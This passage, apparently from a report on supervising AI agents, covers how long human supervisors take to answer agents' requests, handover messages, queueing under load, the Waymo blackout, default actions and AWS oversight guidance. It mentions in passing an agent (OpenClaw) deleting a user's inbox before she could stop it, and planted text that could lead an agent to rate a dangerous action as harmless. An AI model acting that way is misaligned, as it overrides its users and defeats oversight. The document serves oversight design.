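Carrying out a decision can take more than a click. When OpenClaw was clearing Summer Yue's inbox, she noticed and understood the problem quickly, but she had to run to another computer to stop it. A working stop button on her phone would have saved that time, but a louder alert or a better briefing would not.

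Very slow responses are probably a bigger problem for agents than for cars, and most of the delay is likely to come before the supervisor notices the request. A Level 3 driver is always in the driver's seat, and the car keeps checking that they are available. An agent's supervisor may be in a meeting, asleep, on a plane or busy with another agent's request. Suppose the billing supervisor notices messages after 4 minutes on nine nights out of ten and after an hour on the tenth. The average is 9.6 minutes, and with the better briefing the average total is 14.6 minutes, which just fits the budget. But on the tenth night the supervisor is 50 minutes late. A company that relies on supervisors to step in on time needs to know how often the total exceeds the budget, which the average doesn't show.

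### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have timed all four parts for people called back from other work to rescue an AI agent. Studies of related situations each cover part of the total time.

The closest evidence on how long a supervisor needs to catch up on the work predates AI agents. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) cites a 2009 study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions, in which programmers returning to interrupted work rarely began editing within a minute and usually looked around the code for context first. A minute is probably an optimistic lower limit for an agent's supervisor, because those programmers returned to their own work as they had left it, while the supervisor returns to work that the agent has continued. *Omo* also cites research which found that interrupted people compensate by working faster, with more stress and effort, much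 like the hurried drivers in Gold's 5-second group.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish finding the right piece of work from recovering its context. In their example, someone asks an agent to keep the line breaks in a worksheet, in the preview and in the exported PDF, and then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished. The person can easily find the agent's window, but has a harder time remembering the request, seeing that the agent fixed only the preview, and deciding what to tell it next.

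Their own software gives each job a fixed place, either a room in the game Minecraft or a desk in a code editor, in the hope that returning there will remind the person what they meant to do. They have no evidence yet that this helps anyone but themselves. They plan an experiment in which people leave several small projects and return after a short break and again the next day. They will count a return as successful only if the person can say what the job was for, what has happened to it since and what the agent should do next. This is a much better test of whether someone has resumed a job than their first click, and studies of agent supervisors could adopt it unchanged.

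*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful design for measuring the time between opening a request and answering it. Each of its 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge 12 actions that an agent proposed, and the measures include decision time and comprehension. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists the agent's earlier actions in chronological order and the other links them to their combined consequence. A difference in results between these two screens would therefore come from how the information is arranged, not how much of it there is. But the volunteers were there to review actions, so such a study doesn't measure how long a supervisor takes to notice a request and turn to it from other work.

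*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) logged what developers did, and for how long, as they sent 269 prompts to a coding agent. Their activities included watching the agent work, thinking about its actions and checking its code. These developers were supervising the agent, but they were already working with it, so their situation resembles Level 2 driving more than a Level 3 handover to someone who has looked away.

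Companies could fill much of this gap from their own records. Most systems that send approval requests could log when a request was sent, opened and answered. Companies could then measure how long supervisors take to notice a request, but they couldn't separate the time spent understanding the situation from the time spent deciding. They would also need to check a sample of the answers for quality, which the response times don't measure.

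### What a handover message should contain

According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person approving an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state and past actions, and current interfaces do not support this. A supervisor returning from other work has none of this in mind, so a good message must include the parts that matter for the decision.

Many approval requests give the supervisor almost no information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the request had shown a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the file contains. More time would not help the supervisor much unless they used it to open the file.

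Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that an agent's requests should make it clearer whether an action is reversible. They also want people to be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach, or the reverse. If a refusal doesn't specify which is meant, the agent may immediately propose a variation, and the supervisor has to review the context again.

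*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a request in more detail. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and the draft is marked as work in progress.

Under the draft, a request to the supervisor includes the agent's goal, the action it wants to take, its confidence, the current state of the work and the time allowed for an answer. If there are several options, the request lists between two and five, plainly stating the consequences of each and whether the supervisor could undo it. The software must list the options in random or alphabetical order and may recommend at most one. It must also avoid loaded wording, so it may write that an action will delete a booking, but not that it will "unfortunately" delete it.

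The draft also requires at least 60 seconds for every answer, so software that follows it would reject a 10-second handover like the one in a Level 3 car. That limit seems sensible, since very few people could read such a request in 10 seconds.

For the billing agent, a useful message might read:

> The billing run starts at 06:00 and will use the new database to charge customers. The old and new databases differ in 200 records, and I can't tell which version is right. Should I postpone the run? You can restart it at any time. If it goes ahead, some customers may get wrong bills. The 200 records are here.

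The message gives the deadline as a clock time because "in 15 minutes" would mislead someone who opens it 12 minutes later. It puts the urgent question before the diagnosis. The link to the records matters because the agent wrote the summary, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably write a clear but mistaken summary. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found a simple case of this in their own software, where a label still read "working" after the agent had finished. They recommend treating such labels as hints about where to look and keeping the evidence one step away.

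*ParallelPilot* (2026), a prototype for people who run several coding agents at once, has an at-a-glance dashboard that highlights agents with questions, which should help supervisors notice questions sooner. It also attaches a log to each task to preserve its context, which should reduce the time supervisors need to understand the task before they answer. Such logs may be rare in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

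The same study recommends showing people which files an action will touch and what it will change. But it lists as an untested hypothesis that such previews improve decisions rather than just making people more confident. The doubt is reasonable, because a supervisor who has read four tidy sentences about a job could easily believe they understand it.

### Estimating whether the supervisor is ready

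Since people differ so much, a system could estimate how long each person will need before relying on them. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and then add a suitable buffer. They consider the driver's hands and feet and the surrounding traffic well-tested predictors. Gaze direction strongly predicts delay, but cameras measure it poorly when the light is bad or their view is blocked. Heart-rate sensors and similar devices might reveal the driver's mental state, but they are still too noisy to rely on.

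Sato's draft proposes a "human readiness score" for people who approve agents' requests. It runs from 0 to 1 and by default combines five parts:

| What the score looks at | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the person is answering much faster than before | 0.25 |
| Whether the last 10 decisions were all the same | 0.20 |
| Whether the person gives written reasons when asked to | 0.20 |
| How long the session has lasted | 0.20 |
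| Signs of strong emotion, such as erratic response times | 0.15 |

The software stops accepting the person's approvals for 30 minutes if their score is below 0.40 and there is at least one further warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each. The draft describes an employee who approves purchases, taking 45 seconds over each decision at first and under 3 seconds by the fortieth. Suppose they have approved everything, given no reasons and shown no emotion, and are 90 minutes into a session that may last eight hours. They score zero on the first three parts and full marks on the other two, for a total of 0.35, so the software pauses their approvals.

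But if the same person pastes an identical sentence into the reasons box every time, they gain another 0.20, because the draft forbids the software to judge the quality of the reasons. Their score rises to 0.55 and they can carry on. The draft also forbids the software to show people their scores, and this secrecy would make the surveillance that worries Mitchell and colleagues harder to challenge.

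A bigger problem for the Level 3 dilemma is that the score detects rubber-stamping but not when a supervisor has lost track of the work. The billing supervisor has made no decisions that night, so with no hasty approvals to lower their score, they would get close to 1.0 despite knowing nothing about the state of the migration. A useful estimate for them would start from whether they are online, when they last opened the job's log, and how long they took to answer similar messages at that hour. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest looking at whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

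The draft includes a simple check on whether anyone is there. If a person hasn't responded after five minutes, the software by default asks them to confirm they still intend to answer. In the billing example, that wait would use up a third of the budget before anyone learned the supervisor was away, so it would be better to ask before the job starts.

An estimate of readiness may be more useful to an agent than to a car. A car that detects roadworks at short range can't put off the handover, even if the driver seems unready. The billing agent could find out in the evening that its supervisor usually takes 22 minutes to deal with a message at that hour, and schedule its comparison of the two databases at least half an hour before the billing run.

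## When many agents ask the same few people at once

Asking earlier helps the billing agent only if its supervisor is free to answer. Each Level 3 car has its own driver, so if a hundred cars reach the same fog bank, a hundred drivers take over without waiting for one another. Agents often share supervisors, so a request may sit unread behind eight others even when the supervisor is alert and at the screen. That wait uses up the time budget just as a slow response would.

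### A hundred agents and six people

A team's load is the share of its time that requests take up:

load = requests per hour × handling time ÷ staff time per hour

Suppose a hundred agents each send their human supervisors one request an hour, and each request takes 3 minutes to answer. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour. Six supervisors have 360 minutes between them, so they would be busy 83% of the time. A manager might conclude that five would be enough.

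But requests don't arrive at even intervals. The table shows the average wait before someone picks up a request, according to the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that handling times vary widely around the 3-minute average, and that any of the six people can take the next request.

| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait |
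|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 1.8 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 4.7 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 29 minutes |

Going from 60 requests an hour to 100 adds less than two minutes to the wait, but going from 110 to 118 adds 24 minutes if the higher rate lasts long enough. Waits grow this sharply because staff can't save their idle minutes for later. If ten extra requests arrive together, the team has to clear them with the capacity left over from normal work. That takes ten minutes at 60 requests an hour, half an hour at 100, and five hours at 118, by which time more clusters will have arrived.

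Sharing one queue makes waits much shorter. If each of the six people handled requests from only a sixth of the agents, the average wait at the same 83% load would be 15 minutes instead of 1.8, because requests could pile up for one person while a colleague sat idle. But people who take whichever request comes next know less about each agent's work. If catching up added only 36 seconds to each request, the team's capacity would fall to 100 requests an hour, exactly the number arriving, and the queue would keep growing.

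### One fault, three hundred requests

Suppose an outside service used by all hundred agents starts returning errors, and the agents' requests triple to 300 an hour. The team can still handle only 120, so the backlog grows by 180 an hour. After half an hour, 90 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 45 minutes to reach a person. After an hour, a new request will take an hour and a half. If the fault ends then and the rate returns to 100, the team shrinks the backlog by only 20 requests an hour and needs nine hours to clear it.

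This assumes that the agents carry on with other work, and keep sending requests, while they wait. If each agent instead stops until somebody answers, the queue stops growing once about 60 agents are waiting, because the other 40 produce 120 requests an hour, which the team can just manage. Each request then takes about half an hour to be answered. How much harm the waiting does depends on where the agents have stopped.

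The company could not predict such a surge from its records of ordinary days. If the agents got stuck independently, the number of requests would stay between about 80 and 120 in 19 hours out of 20, and would practically never reach 300. But agents built alike run the same model, depend on the same services and receive the same updates, so they tend to run into the same problem at the same time. The company would need 15 people to keep pace with 300 requests an hour, and 18, three times as many as on a normal day, to bring the load back to 83%.

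If a shared fault causes all the extra requests, a supervisor may be able to settle them with one answer, provided the software groups them. Staff who receive them one at a time may take a while to realize that they are all answering the same question.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

San Francisco began losing power at 1:09 on a Saturday afternoon, after a fire at a substation. The outage peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark along major roads.

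Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

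At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo product director said that the cars coped well at first, but that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, and replies slowed down. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of its cars entered that area between noon and 11 pm, so each car stopped about twice on average. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the local transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts each stoppage as a separate car.

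At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. According to SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Even one blocked ambulance can do serious harm. Somebody also had to retrieve a car in person at least 63 times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

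Waymo's telephone line for first responders jammed as well. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the local politician who called the hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The mayor reached Waymo's management almost immediately by contacting executives directly, but a dispatcher with only the hotline number could not do that.

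Waymo did not suspend its service at once, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when electricity would return were also too optimistic. Eventually Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Pausing earlier would have reduced the flow of new requests, and a company can pause its service much faster than it can find and train more staff.

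### Too few staff, too many questions or a badly managed queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made that day or how long they waited, so outsiders can't calculate the load. But a rough estimate raises doubts that the problem was simply a shortage of staff. Waymo has said that its remote staff's exchanges with cars typically last only seconds (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work. Seventy people, the number on duty worldwide two months later, could do that in 50 minutes.

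At 5 minutes per request, however, the same crossings would have produced 583 hours of work. Seventy people working ten hours each supply 700 hours, so these requests would have taken up 83% of their time before they helped any cars in other cities. The requests may therefore have taken far longer than usual, come in sharp bursts or been repeated by cars that were still stuck. The staff may also have received them in a poor order.

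*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which Smith wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raises bad ordering of requests as one possibility. Smith had seen a weakness across the industry in how companies sort, queue and assign requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Doing this badly can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. If one stuck car is behind another, answering the rear car first achieves nothing. Staff therefore need to know which car to free first, which a system that treats every car separately can't show.

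Smith considered two other explanations: the power cut had taken down the wireless connection, or the cars were rejecting all the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the backlog as the main cause but doesn't rule out that the cars also rejected some advice.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not an apparent software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). This description fits the late pause and the jammed hotline. But it slightly understates the role of the cars' design, which had them request human confirmation for something the cars could usually do alone. Waymo has since said it is adapting those checks to its current fleet size.

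In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure companies have backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want companies to be required to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Queueing arithmetic supports this proposal. A large team can work at a higher load than a small one without long waits on normal days, so a growing company can keep proportionally less capacity in reserve. But a citywide fault affects all of its cars there at once.

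Koopman also wants proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, which might damage roads and communications as well as the power supply. The law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had already proposed in October 2025 that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise could expose an overloaded queue that would not appear in a year of ordinary operating records.

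After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this sends the whole fleet one answer, which reduces the number of requests without adding staff. It also removes some human checks, and Waymo has not published figures on whether the cars make more mistakes without them. At the hearing, the company said it had added a triage system for operational problems and more training for the people who answer the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that it has also promised a line that stays open during large events.

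Waymo would not tell the hearing how many cars it had per remote worker or when it would expand its capacity. The worldwide totals it published in February 2026 work out to about 43 cars per worker on duty. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of these workers are in the Philippines.

Waymo seems to have published times only for the connection, not for how long a car waits for a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help cars, and all seven refused to say. So nobody outside these companies can work out how busy their staff are on an ordinary day, let alone in a blackout.

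### Why a blocked robotaxi isn't a Level 3 handover

Waymo's remote staff only answer questions, and the car does the driving. Answering is their job, so a request doesn't interrupt some other activity, such as watching a film. A single request is also rarely urgent.

Timely human answers became necessary again because so many cars were waiting at once that they blocked streets an ambulance and fire engines needed. Most of the individual requests had no such deadline, but premise 3 of the dilemma, that a human must act before a deadline, was true for the fleet that evening. Premise 5, that nothing else prevents the harm, was also true in places, because a car's usual response to uncertainty was to stop, and the streets were blocked partly by stopped cars.

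According to Smith, a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, not Level 4. This challenge is reasonable, since such a car relies on a person for the fallback. But a stalled robotaxi is harder to move than a Level 3 car, whose driver can take the wheel. Among Waymo's remote staff, only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

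In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that the self-driving truck company Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. That protects each truck, but a company also has to plan for fifty trucks needing to pull off at the same exit at the same time.

### How many agents one person can supervise

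The number of agents one supervisor can handle depends on how often the agents ask and how long each answer takes. If each agent made one 3-minute request per hour, a supervisor could handle 20 agents with no time to spare, or about 17 at the 83% load of the worked example. If each agent instead needed 15 minutes of the supervisor's thought every half hour, two agents would fill the supervisor's whole day.

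Most programmers seem to stay near the lower end. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed a month of activity in Claude Code and found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once. The data exclude any agents from other companies that these users were running, and they show how many agents people chose to run, which may be fewer than they could manage.

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the programmer Osmani expects two agents working on new architectural problems to exhaust a person faster than four doing well-defined migrations. He describes a day that begins comfortably with two agents, but after adding a third and a fourth, the programmer is accepting their work by noon without reviewing it carefully. This is one person's view, but it suggests that a company that tracks only waiting times could mistake rubber-stamping for efficiency, because supervisors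 can always shorten their queue by reading less.

Anthropic has published much more detailed figures about its own employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. In the research department the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report.

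A ratio of six to one doesn't mean each employee can supervise six agents. As Park explains, the count includes the helper agents that a main agent starts, which may never contact the employee. It also leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and is based on a 40-hour work week, although agents can also run overnight.

Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, an employee with five sessions open would on average have one agent working and four waiting. But *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) warns that measuring idle agents by the clock treats a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that the report never discusses whether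 keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting matters for safety only if some of the waiting agents have urgent problems.

The employees can't easily tell which ones do. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares the agents to two children asking for help with the same concern, though one wants a juice box opened and the other is bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to a well-known paper on human-agent teamwork, in which Gary Klein and colleagues argued that an agent needs some model of what the people around it are doing and plan to do. Without one, an agent has little basis for deciding whether its question justifies an interruption.

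Most employees also cannot keep up by reading everything. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Hochstein reports that in engineering and research, a week of one person's agent output would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who did nothing else for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. Supervisors don't need to read every line, but they do need a way to choose what to read.

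Employees have responded by spending more of their time managing agents. The share of their sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These figures are approximate because an automatic classifier produced them from 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

Employees have built an agent that sorts the requests from other agents. Suppose that 30 of the 300 requests an hour in the shared-fault example were urgent. If the sorting agent put those 30 first, they would take up a quarter of the team's capacity and wait less than a minute on average, while the other 270 piled up. This would be a large improvement for little money, provided that the sorting agent recognised the urgent requests. If it ran on the same model as the agents it was sorting, it might misjudge the same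 unfamiliar fault in the same way.

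## What the agent should do when nobody answers

Even in a well-sorted queue, some requests will reach their deadline unanswered. An agent's default action is what it does when this happens. Every agent has one, even if nobody chose it, because software with no instructions for this case will either wait forever or carry on. Makers of Level 3 cars have less freedom in choosing a default, since Regulation 157 sets out what the car must do if its driver never responds.

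### How a Level 3 car stops without its driver

Suppose the car approaching the roadworks requests a takeover, but the driver has fainted. Under the United Nations rules, the car must keep driving at first. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for instance because something is blocking the lane. If the driver doesn't respond to the increasingly insistent warnings, the car must begin a controlled stop, called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

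The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is in. A car approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop. The driver can still take over at any point. If the driver doesn't, the car reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't continue its trip. The automation switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again until somebody drives it.

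The car checks whether the driver is available before it needs to hand over control, at roadworks for example. If it can't confirm that the driver is available, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. A sleeping driver therefore sets off this sequence even on an empty road.

At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for the full 10 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would need about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop. The car may not detect roadworks that far ahead, so the controlled stop can't be the only safeguard. The regulation also requires the car to be able to stop before a blockage in its lane from any speed at which it operates. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve by itself, whether or not it is waiting for the driver.

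Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to start steering or braking, though not for the slowest. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. The 10-second deadline isn't final, though, because a slow driver can still interrupt the stop.

This weakens premise 5 of the dilemma, that nothing else prevents the harm. A driver who never responds should end up in a stationary car rather than in the roadworks. But premise 5 remains true in some cases, because another vehicle can hit the stationary car. A driver who rounds a bend at 130 km/h and sees that car 150 metres ahead has about four seconds to brake or change lanes. A car with a severe failure may also be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, which the regulation allows for. An attentive driver would often have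 steered around the roadworks without stopping, so some of the remaining risk comes from the driver's failure to respond.

### Six default actions and when each is safe

A car that nobody takes over has to stop sooner or later. An agent has more options:

| Default action | Safe if | Unsafe example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing gets worse in the meantime, and the agent can resume later | An agent pauses a network repair while an overload spreads |
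| Refuse the action | Leaving it out does no harm, and the rest of the job doesn't depend on it | An agent declines to renew a website's security certificate, which expires at midnight |
| Undo | The earlier steps are reversible, and there is time to reverse them | An agent restores yesterday's stock list and erases today's orders |
| Continue with a smaller part | The part left out is separate from the rest | An agent updates a hotel's website but not its room list, and the hotel sells a room twice |
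| Pass the request to another person | That person has the time, knowledge and authority to decide | A night receptionist gets a question about which payroll records to delete |
| Proceed | Acting is likely to do less harm than not acting | An agent sends a confidential file to an address it has guessed |

An agent that gets no answer can wait, which leaves its request open, or refuse, which means treating the silence as a "no" and moving on. The two can look the same from outside because the action doesn't happen in either case. But if the agent is waiting, a "yes" that arrives three hours late could set off a command that made sense only under the old conditions. Approvals therefore need an expiry time, after which the agent has to ask again.

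Undoing an action is safe only if the action is reversible, meaning that somebody can fully undo its effects for a known period without too much expense or disruption. If an email service lets people cancel a message for 30 seconds, sending it is reversible for that long. Undoing an action also has its own risks. In the network example, reversing the last change might have brought back the original outage.

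Passing the request on to a second person uses up the time budget. If the first person has ten minutes of a fifteen-minute budget, the second has five, and needs part of that to notice the message and understand the problem from the beginning. The agent also needs another default in case the second person doesn't answer either.

Proceeding is the hardest default to justify, but it is sometimes right. The earlier formula for when to ask can be adapted here: the agent should proceed if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong action, is less than the loss from doing nothing. Suppose a wrong change to a network would cause ten hours of outage, and doing nothing would cause four. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 77% expects to lose 2.3 hours by acting, so it acts. But if it is as overconfident as the Gemini model that predicted 77% and achieved 22%, the expected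 loss is 7.8 hours and it should have left the network alone. A company that allows this default should base it on how often the agent has succeeded at similar tasks and disregard the agent's stated confidence.

### The billing agent at 05:45

Suppose the billing agent's company has 50,000 customers. At 05:45 the agent finds the 200 mismatched records and messages a supervisor, who is asleep. The agent has until 06:00.

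Waiting doesn't help, because the billing run starts at 06:00 with or without an answer. Refusing to touch the 200 records leads to the same wrong bills. If the agent chooses the more plausible-looking version of each record, it may reduce the number of wrong bills, but it may also overwrite the evidence a person would need to correct them.

Stopping would have been worse earlier in the night, when the agent was still copying customers to the new database. If a customer it had already copied paid a bill and the payment reached only the old database, the new one would still show a debt and the billing run would charge them again. Customers the agent hadn't yet copied would get no bill.

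Undoing the migration means returning to the old database and losing the night's work. If that takes 40 minutes, the run will start before the agent has finished restoring the database. The old records may also have been wrong, in which case the company would lose the night's work and still send wrong bills.

The best default is probably to continue with a smaller part of the job. The agent marks the 200 customers so that the billing run skips them and charges only the other 49,800. Their records match the old database, so their bills should be no worse than before the migration. The 200 get their bills a few days late, after someone has looked at their records.

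Setting the 200 records aside works only if the billing software can skip customers and no other customer's bill depends on those records. If some of them set the discounts for a whole group of companies, other customers' bills will be wrong too. The company also needs to limit how many records the agent can set aside. Two hundred mismatches out of 50,000 look like stray errors, but 20,000 would suggest that the copying itself had failed, and the agent should then stop all the bills from going out if it can. If the company has authorised the agent to postpone the run by itself, waiting is safe and the agent doesn't need to set anything aside.

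### Choosing the default before the job starts

Several of these defaults work only if somebody has prepared for them. Undoing requires a backup, setting records aside requires permission to change the billing list, and passing the question on requires a colleague who has agreed to be on call. The supervisor can arrange these in the evening, while awake and familiar with the plan. Otherwise the agent would have to choose a default at 05:45, just after encountering something it doesn't understand.

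One default won't do for the whole night, though. Assuming that undoing takes 40 minutes, the company might choose these:

| Stage | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Before copying starts | Don't start |
| While copying | Finish the current customer, then pause; if there is still no answer by 05:20, undo |
| While comparing the databases | Set the mismatched records aside and finish the rest |
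| After billing starts | Hold the bills that haven't gone out, and leave the others for a person |

Pausing during the copying is acceptable only if no payments arrive overnight, or if the company can add them to both databases. Even then, it is safe only until 05:20, because after that the agent can no longer undo the migration before the run.

Regulation 157's rule for planned events, that the car must ask early enough to stop if nobody responds, can be adapted for agents:

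latest time to ask = deadline − time people need to answer − time the default action takes

If the supervisor needs 22 minutes and setting the records aside takes 5, the billing agent has to ask by 05:33 to finish before the bills go out at 06:00. If its only default were an undo that takes 40 minutes, it would have to ask by 04:58. It asked at 05:45, so it can wait for an answer only until 05:55, when it has to start setting the records aside. A timer set for the full 15 minutes would expire just as the first wrong bills went out.

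Carmakers must also tell the approval authorities in advance which situations trigger a takeover request and which failures trigger an immediate stop. They have to demonstrate the car's responses in an inspection and, where relevant, in track tests. A company could test its agent in a similar way by running the migration on a copy of the data, withholding every answer and interrupting the work at random points. After each interruption, somebody would check whether any customer was in both databases and whether the agent could resume. The test would need many interruptions, because if one stop in ten went wrong, even 30 would miss the problem about 4% of the time. The company should also test the stop button on the device the supervisor will have at hand, since Summer Yue could stop OpenClaw only from the computer it was running on.

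### What Amazon tells developers about timeouts

Engineers who build approval systems already plan for reviewers who don't respond. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists approval systems without timeouts as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. AWS says that when the time runs out, the software should notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or use a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation".

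In one design AWS describes, the job pauses and sends a token to an approval program, which shows the decision to a reviewer. The job resumes when the program returns the token with a yes or no. If the token doesn't come back in time, a timer sends the job down a separate path that the developer wrote for this case. Some of Amazon's other agent tools leave the timeout to the developer's application, so a developer who forgets to add one may get an agent that waits forever.

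Even waiting can fail for a technical reason. Amazon's AgentCore service regularly checks whether an agent is still running. If the code that waits for a reviewer blocks the agent's reply to these checks, the service ends the session after 15 minutes. The agent would then stop at whatever point it had reached, even though its developer meant it to wait safely.

A companion guide, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without notice, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. If nobody answers, a medium-risk action therefore goes ahead, while a high-risk one usually does not. The notice adds protection only if the operator reads it while they can still reverse the action, so it is unlikely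 to help when the action becomes permanent after an hour and the operator checks messages twice a day.

AWS wants the final rating of an action's risk to come from fixed rules, not a language model. Otherwise, an attacker who plants text in material the agent reads could persuade the model to label a dangerous action as harmless. The same reasoning applies to defaults, because if the agent can choose how to treat a supervisor's silence, anyone who manipulates the agent can control that choice.

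Blocking is a sensible fallback for a deletion or a payment, because neither has any effect until it is carried out. It is less sensible when the harm would come from a process already under way. If the billing agent asked to correct the 200 records and the software blocked the correction, the run would still start at 06:00. AWS leaves the length of the timeout and the choice of fallback to developers, which is reasonable because jobs differ. But if a developer uses "block" for everything, the job can still go wrong even though the agent takes no unapproved action.

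### Who is answerable for a request nobody had time to answer

Suppose the billing company chose no default action and 200 customers got wrong bills. The log shows that the agent notified the supervisor at 05:45 and got no reply, so someone reading it could easily blame the supervisor.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its reputation at the person's expense.

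A supervisor who gets a message they can't answer in time fits this description well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. The billing supervisor nominally had the power, since they could have postponed the run with one click, but they were asleep and knew nothing about the 200 records. A supervisor needs both power and knowledge before the deadline, so an arrangement that takes 22 minutes to provide them when only 15 are available doesn't meet the conditions, however conscientious the supervisor is.

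### What Article 14 requires, and from when

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". The system's provider must build in some of these measures, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must put others in place.

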